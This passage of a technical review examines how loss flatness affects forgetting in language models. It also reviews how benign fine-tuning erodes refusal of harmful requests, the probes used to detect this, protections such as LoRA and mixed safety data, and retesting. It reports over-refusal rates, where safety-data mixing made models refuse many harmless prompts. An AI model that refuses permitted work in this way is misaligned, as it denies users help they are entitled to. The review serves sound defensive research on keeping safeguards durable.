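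The clearest result came from the 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. After both models were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, loss on the pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, an 80% smaller increase. SAM helped least when the models were fine-tuned on Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers, perhaps because it resembles the pretraining text more closely than the other fine-tuning datasets do.

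SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. On code, music texts and mathematical questions, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, but SAM models kept improving. Matching the loss rules out a simple difference in the quality of the starting models, including the possibility that SAM helped only by slowing down pretraining, which would have the same effect as stopping early.

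Changing the learning rate also reduced forgetting:

- **Higher peak rate:** The best peak rate for the pretrained model was 0.0003. Higher rates gave less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss, even when they made the pretrained model worse.
- **Shorter decay:** The pretrained model was best when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training. Forgetting was lowest with a decay of 5%, the shortest that they tried.

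These results support the link between learning rates and forgetting more directly than SmolLM3's checkpoints do, because the researchers changed one setting at a time. They also complicate the evidence on longer pretraining. When Watts and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, they lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 to get the best pretraining loss. The lower rate may explain some of the extra sensitivity of their longest-trained AdamW models. It does not affect their comparison of AdamW with SAM, because both used the same rates.

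#### Curvature along the update

To find out whether flattening explained the benefit, Watts and colleagues measured the directional curvature of the pretraining loss along the actual update from fine-tuning on code. The curvature rose with longer pretraining, but it was consistently lower and rose more slowly in the SAM models. A higher peak learning rate also lowered it. This is the strongest evidence for the second premise, because the interventions that reduced forgetting also reduced the curvature along the fine-tuning update.

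The researchers conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss along the update, not by making the update shorter. Lower curvature supports the claim about flattening, but it does not rule out a shorter update as well. Each model also moved in its own direction, so fine-tuning may have taken the SAM models along a flatter route through an otherwise similar landscape. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because random noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights also did less damage to the SAM models. Their landscape was therefore flatter on average too.

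#### A billion-parameter model

Since much of the sensitivity arises while the learning rate falls, Watts and colleagues used SAM only in that phase. In a 60-million-parameter model, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to pretraining compute, compared with about 100% for using SAM throughout.

They then applied the method to OLMo-2-1B. Starting from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, they trained one copy with AdamW and another with SAM for 50 billion more tokens, while lowering the learning rate. The two copies averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks. They fine-tuned both to the same loss on each new dataset and compared the drops in the average score. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath and by 22% after StackMathQA, both mathematics datasets, and by 35% after Tülu-3.

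The result for music texts is less clear. The paper says at one point that SAM helped on all four datasets, but its conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting on music. Music was one of the datasets where SAM helped the small models most, so the benefit does not carry over reliably to larger models.

SAM also reduced the damage from quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes them slightly without any new training data, so it tests sensitivity without the complications of learning a task. The SAM model lost 40% less of the average score, but most of the difference came from the mathematics test GSM8K:

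| Benchmark | AdamW before | AdamW after | SAM before | SAM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| The other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction is 17%, again measured from the AdamW model's starting score. SAM still helps on most of the other tests, but the headline figure depends heavily on GSM8K and on a single pair of pretrained models.

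### Training with random noise

Chen and colleagues flattened the loss with a simpler method, the GO optimizer. At each pretraining step, they add random noise to the weights, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights. This minimizes the average loss under noise, which for small noise equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the Hessian's trace. Unlike SAM, it needs only one gradient per step.

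In one experiment, two GPT-2 models with 127 million parameters were pretrained for 300,000 steps, one with AdamW and the other with GO, and then fine-tuned on Alpaca with AdamW. The loss on pretraining text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the model pretrained with AdamW and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the one pretrained with GO, so GO reduced forgetting by about 27%. Both models learned the new data at nearly the same rate.

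In a second experiment, they pretrained models for 40,000 steps with several methods, including SAM and a form of dropout that adds noise to the model's internal activity. They then compared forgetting after fine-tuning had moved the weights the same distance. The table gives the rise in loss on pretraining text after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and after fine-tuning to a distance 200 times shorter than the noise:

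| Pretraining method | Noise | Fine-tuning on code | Fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.63 | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| SAM, $\rho=1$ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Light dropout | 0.19 | 3.99 | 1.19 |
| Heavy dropout | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GO | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Because the distance is fixed, longer updates cannot explain these differences. GO and the stronger version of SAM greatly reduced forgetting, which supports the second premise. But models that moved the same distance may not have learned the same amount, so the table does not show which method best balances learning and forgetting.

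In Chen and colleagues' results, resistance to noise does not strictly correspond to resistance to forgetting, although they say it does. The model with light dropout was much less sensitive to noise than the AdamW model, yet it forgot twice as much after fine-tuning on code. The stronger SAM model was three times as sensitive to noise as the GO model but forgot slightly less at this distance, although GO did better at longer distances. After fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, even the weaker SAM model forgot more than the AdamW model, a rise of 2.23 against 1.85.

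The figures also count against their proposal that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning. In the AdamW model, fine-tuning on code did three times as much damage as the noise, although it moved the parameters only 1/200 as far. If the loss were quadratic over both distances, the curvature along the fine-tuning update would be more than 100,000 times the average. The loss is not quadratic that far from the starting point, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that average flatness is a poor guide to the curvature along a particular update.

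Results also conflict on how sensitivity changes during pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that the low-loss region around their GPT-2 model widened as pretraining continued, whereas Springer and colleagues found that models became more sensitive to noise. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. A 40,000-step GPT-2 run covers about 160 tokens per parameter, while Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-parameter models on about 130 to 4,300. Sensitivity could fall early in pretraining and rise later. Measuring one model with the same noise throughout a much longer run would test this.

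## What is lost when refusal fails, and what protects it

A model that starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to tell them apart from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but refuse less often. The harmful-compliance rate can be the same in both cases, but developers would have to teach the distinction again only in the first. In the second, they would only have to restore the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, or keep fine-tuning from weakening that link.

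### Refusal scores inside the model

Guo and colleagues looked for traces of refusal inside Llama-3.1 after safety training on 10,000 examples, and again after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They used a technique called the logit lens. A language model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ that leaves layer $\ell$:

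$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

The scores $z_\ell$ show which token the model would choose if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The researchers listed tokens typical of refusals and tokens typical of compliant answers. They then took the highest score among the refusal tokens at the point where the answer begins and subtracted the highest score among the compliance tokens.

Before the harmless fine-tuning, refusal scores on harmful prompts rose through the late layers and overtook compliance scores. Afterwards, refusal scores still rose, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin of refusal over compliance never became positive. For example, if the best refusal token scores 12 in both models while the best compliance token goes from 9 to 14, the margin falls from 3 to −2.

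The result suggests that fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it. It is weaker evidence that the model still detects harm, because all the prompts in this test were harmful and refusal scores might also rise on harmless ones.

### Swapping activations between models

The logit lens only observes a model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened with activation patching. They ran both models on the same harmful prompt, copied the vector at one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned model finish the computation. The effect of a patch is the share of the difference between the two models that it transfers:

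$$\text{Effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Here $m$ is the refusal margin at the output, and the donor is the model that supplies the vector. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin. If the margins were 3 and −2 as above, the patch would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to about 2.8. Copying the vector from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained model made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

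The researchers conclude that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. However, the 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Only the normalization and the multiplication by $W_U$ follow the last layer, so patching that layer's output gives the fine-tuned model the donor's scores, apart from any changes that fine-tuning made to those two steps. The effect would be close to 100% even if all the damage had occurred in the first layer.

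Comparing layers is more informative. The effect of patching grew with depth, which fits a change in the late layers. But each patch replaced the vector at only one token. Later layers also use the other tokens' vectors, which still came from the fine-tuned model, so a patch in an early layer could fail even if the damage began there.

### A fixed probe for harmfulness

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* tests recognition of harm more directly. The researchers trained linear probes to detect harmfulness from the internal activity of eight chat models. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a vector's entries with a threshold. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 versions of the models fine-tuned on harmless data. Freezing the probes tests whether the information is still where it was in the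 original model, since a new probe for each version could have found it wherever fine-tuning had moved it.

They applied the probes at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the request from the answer. The model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token.

The table compares fine-tuned models whose harmful-compliance rate rose by at least 10 points with those whose rate rose less. Separation is the distance between the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The first two rows show separation as a share of the original model's.

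| | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation, refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Median separation, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed in place. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that models still refused were at 0.62, and those they answered were at 0.39.

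The probe at the second position seems to reflect the model's inclination to refuse more than the harmfulness of the prompt. In the original models, it flagged 47–83% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1–6%. The findings therefore fit a model that still recognizes harm but has become less inclined to refuse.

This evidence is limited because the harmful and harmless requests came mostly from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and the researchers make no causal claim. They note that harmfulness is detectable even in models without safety training, so detecting it after refusal is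 weakened does not prove that everything safety training added has survived.

The probes also suggest that the damage begins before the last layer. Models that kept refusing and models that did not began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

### Forgetting that a few examples reverse

If a model still recognizes harm, a little training should make it refuse again. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the harmful-compliance rate back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, while a model fine-tuned on 5,000 needed 50. Even without further training, starting each answer with a fixed apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256.

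In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this pattern spurious forgetting, meaning that a model keeps its underlying knowledge but stops applying it to a task. In their safety experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none after training on ten examples designed to make it obedient. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored its refusal rate to about 99%.

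However, training on ten refusals might teach a model to refuse everything, so quick recovery does not prove that it still recognizes harm. An answer that begins with an apology is also likely to continue as a refusal, whatever the request. Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on general benchmarks but did not report how often they refused harmless requests. In the two models trained on 10,000 safety examples and then fully fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless ones, recovery lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen.

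Zheng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with facts about invented people. They taught a model to answer questions about one group, then trained it on a second group. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the first group and tested the copies on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during those 150 steps, and to 96% for copies saved at the end of training. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. An equivalent test for refusal would retrain a model to refuse a few kinds of harmful request, then test it on other kinds and on harmless requests that look similar.

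Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for facts. They trained a transformer on two sets of facts and then on new facts whose answers overlapped with only one of them. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later eroded slowly. In a simplified model, the internal representations of all facts share a component of strength $\alpha$. Training on new facts then moves the representation $h$ of every old fact in nearly the same way:

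$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The vector $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. This common shift hides the old facts but keeps their positions relative to one another, so the shift is reversible. Smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the common shift in the transformer eliminated the collapse.

Harmless fine-tuning might hide refusals in a similar way, since every helpful answer pushes the model towards complying. But a purely common shift would move harmful and harmless requests equally, and in the probe results only the harmful ones moved. Refusal also did not return by itself in Guo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama models, where the harmful-compliance rate was still 67% to 75% after 5,000 harmless examples.

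Recovered refusals may also work differently from the original ones. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) studied Llama-3-8B models trained on refusals mixed into other data. Removing the main direction in the model's activity that separated harmful from harmless prompts eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals, but only 6% of refusals in the models trained on the mixed data. Low compliance with harmful requests therefore does not prove that training has preserved or repaired the original mechanism.

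### Limiting movement and flattening the loss

Guo and colleagues compared ordinary full fine-tuning with two possible protections: LoRA, which restricts how the weights can move, and ASAM, which optimizes for a flatter loss. The table gives their results for the Llama-3.1 model with 10,000 safety examples. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model complied with no harmful requests and scored 63.1% on MMLU.

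| Method | Harmful compliance after 100 examples | Harmful compliance after 5,000 | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

LoRA protected both refusal and general ability better than ASAM did. The methods ranked in the same order on the Qwen model with the same safety training, where harmful-compliance rates after 5,000 examples were 57.6% for full fine-tuning, 34.2% for ASAM and 16.7% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning also damaged general ability. It left the Llama model's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model had lost nearly all of the ability that the test measures.

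ASAM's protection was probably weaker because it computed its perturbations on Alpaca examples. It therefore favoured weights where the Alpaca loss was flat, but the refusal loss could still be steep there. In the pretraining experiments by Watts and colleagues, SAM instead flattened the loss on the old data, which is the loss that determines forgetting.

Limiting how far the weights move helps even when the steep directions are unknown. Damage grows with the square of the distance but only in proportion to the curvature, so halving the length of an update reduces the damage more than halving the curvature does. LoRA also rules out many directions. Guo and colleagues did not report how far each method moved the weights, so this explanation remains an inference.

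The training settings also differed. All the runs made five passes over the data, but the batch size was 20 for full fine-tuning, 10 for ASAM and 32 for LoRA. With 100 examples, that means about 25, 50 and 20 steps. ASAM did less damage than full fine-tuning despite taking twice as many steps at the same learning rate, so the table may understate its benefit. LoRA's learning rate was four times as high, but it isn't directly comparable because LoRA trained different parameters. More importantly, nobody matched the runs on how well they learned the Alpaca data, so LoRA may have preserved refusal partly by learning less.

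*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal step counts and batch sizes. After 200 steps on general or programming instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34–59% of harmful requests under LoRA and 53–84% under full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23–34% and 41–71%. LoRA reduced the damage but did not keep either model safe.

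LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that it may learn a demanding new task less well. ASAM, like SAM, roughly doubles the computation of training.

### Flattening only safety-relevant weights

Developers could instead flatten the refusal loss itself during safety training. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* introduces a method of this kind, ShaPO, for training on pairs of safer and less safe answers. It works in three stages:

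1. Train a linear probe to separate safe from unsafe answers by the model's activity in the last layer.
2. Select the 1% of neurons whose output vectors are most similar to the probe's direction.
3. During safety training, apply SAM's uphill perturbation only to the weights of those neurons, but update all the weights.

The restriction is meant to leave other abilities free to adapt. In a preliminary test, perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons, chosen this way, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss.

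Selective flattening reduced unsafe answers only slightly more than flattening all the weights on four unfamiliar benchmarks. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. The average share of unsafe answers was 28.8% without flattening, 26.8% with flattening of all the weights and 26.3% with selective flattening. Under a second automated judge, the shares were 16.9%, 15.1% and 14.1%. On data like the training set, flattening all the weights led to fewer unsafe answers than selective flattening.

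ShaPO lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue more than the other methods did, from 25.2 before safety training to 6.2. DPO also lowered this sharpness considerably, to 15.0, without any flattening step. But DPO did not make refusals durable in a similar experiment by Guo and colleagues, where a DPO-trained Llama-3.1 model complied with no harmful requests before fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and with 67.0% afterward.

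The experiments tested ShaPO on unfamiliar requests and with mislabelled training data, but not after later fine-tuning, so they do not show whether it would protect refusals from an update. Training Llama-3-8B with ShaPO took 89 minutes instead of 46, even though the method uses the perturbed gradient only at every fifth step.

### Lower learning rates and frozen layers

A lower learning rate is the simplest way to limit how far the parameters move, and it preserved more general ability in the experiments by Rofin and colleagues. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that models also gave more harmful answers at higher rates, and recommends a conservative rate. A lower rate requires more training steps for the same amount of learning.

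A lower learning rate does not guarantee safety. The fully fine-tuned Llama models that complied with 53–84% of harmful requests were trained at less than half the rate Guo and colleagues used, although for more steps.

Zheng and colleagues froze the model's lowest layers. After training on the ten examples that made Llama-2-7B-Chat obedient, the harmful-compliance rate was 99.8% with no frozen layers, 79.6% with three and 1.2% with six. They attribute spurious forgetting to shifts that begin in the lowest layers and accumulate through the higher ones. Guo and colleagues' emphasis on the last layer is compatible with this if a change that starts in the lowest layers becomes decisive only near the output. Freezing layers also leaves fewer weights to train, so its success does not prove that the damage starts in the lowest layers.

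Freezing layers can make new material harder to learn. With six layers frozen, the success rate for teaching Llama-3-8B new facts fell from 62.5% to 51.5%. On a series of instruction tasks, however, the average score rose from 47.4 to 51.9, so the effect of freezing on learning depends on how much the new task requires the model to change.

### Mixing in safety data

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data counters the loss of refusal, because when one of these refusals becomes less likely, it produces a gradient that makes it more likely again. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this while training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. They added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful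 answers.

They used the safety examples either to train the model on the supplied answers or for distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's token scores on those answers. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. The figures are averages over three task orders.

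| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful | Mistral: refused harmless | Llama: complied with harmful | Llama: refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made Mistral refuse two thirds of these harmless prompts. Llama already refused most of them, but on XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, its refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation mostly kept each model as it was, which is useful if the model starts out safe, but Mistral did not, and it still complied with almost half the harmful requests.

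Scores on the three tasks barely differed between the methods, so a developer who tested only the new tasks would miss the over-refusal. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced over-refusal. In two task orders, this lowered Mistral's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 11 to 15 points but raised its compliance rate on harmful ones by 1 to 6 points.

Task training without safety data made Llama comply with more harmful requests and refuse far fewer harmless ones. Like the probe results, this suggests that harmless fine-tuning weakens a general tendency to refuse.

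### Warning signs and retesting

Training loss that falls unusually fast to near zero is the easiest warning sign to check, because training software already records the loss. Such a drop may mean the answers are so alike that the model can fit them with one rule, as in *Attack via Overfitting*. It can also be a false alarm, since the models that Carlsson and colleagues trained to near-zero loss on varied stories wrote better afterwards.

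More importantly, a loss alarm would miss most of the failures described here. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the LoRA models saw each of 1,600 examples only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize them, yet many lost refusals. A safety test is therefore worth running even when the loss curve looks normal, though a sudden fall in loss is still a good reason to run one.

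The frozen probe gives a more specific warning. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, separation at the end of the template had dropped to a median of 0.50 after 25 of 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, less than half of the eventual rise in harmful compliance had occurred. In seven of the eight models, every run that would end with weakened refusal already had less separation than every run that would not.

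The probe requires only one pass through the model per request, with no generated answers. It also requires the original model and a labelled set of harmful and harmless requests. Developers have to calibrate it separately for each model. Some fine-tuned Gemma models kept only 42–50% of the separation, although their harmful compliance had risen by no more than 8 points, while similar values in other models accompanied much larger rises.

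Only a test of the model's answers measures refusal itself, and its result may not hold after later updates. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments without safety data, training Llama on science questions raised its harmful-compliance rate from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. In the probe study, runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds differed by up to 26 points. Developers therefore need to retest after every fine-tune, even when they reuse a recipe that was safe before.

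Each retest requires generating a few hundred answers and judging them reliably. With 240 harmful requests, the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Automated judges add some error. The two judges in the probe study agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA but in 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which made the answers less fluent. The test also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone.
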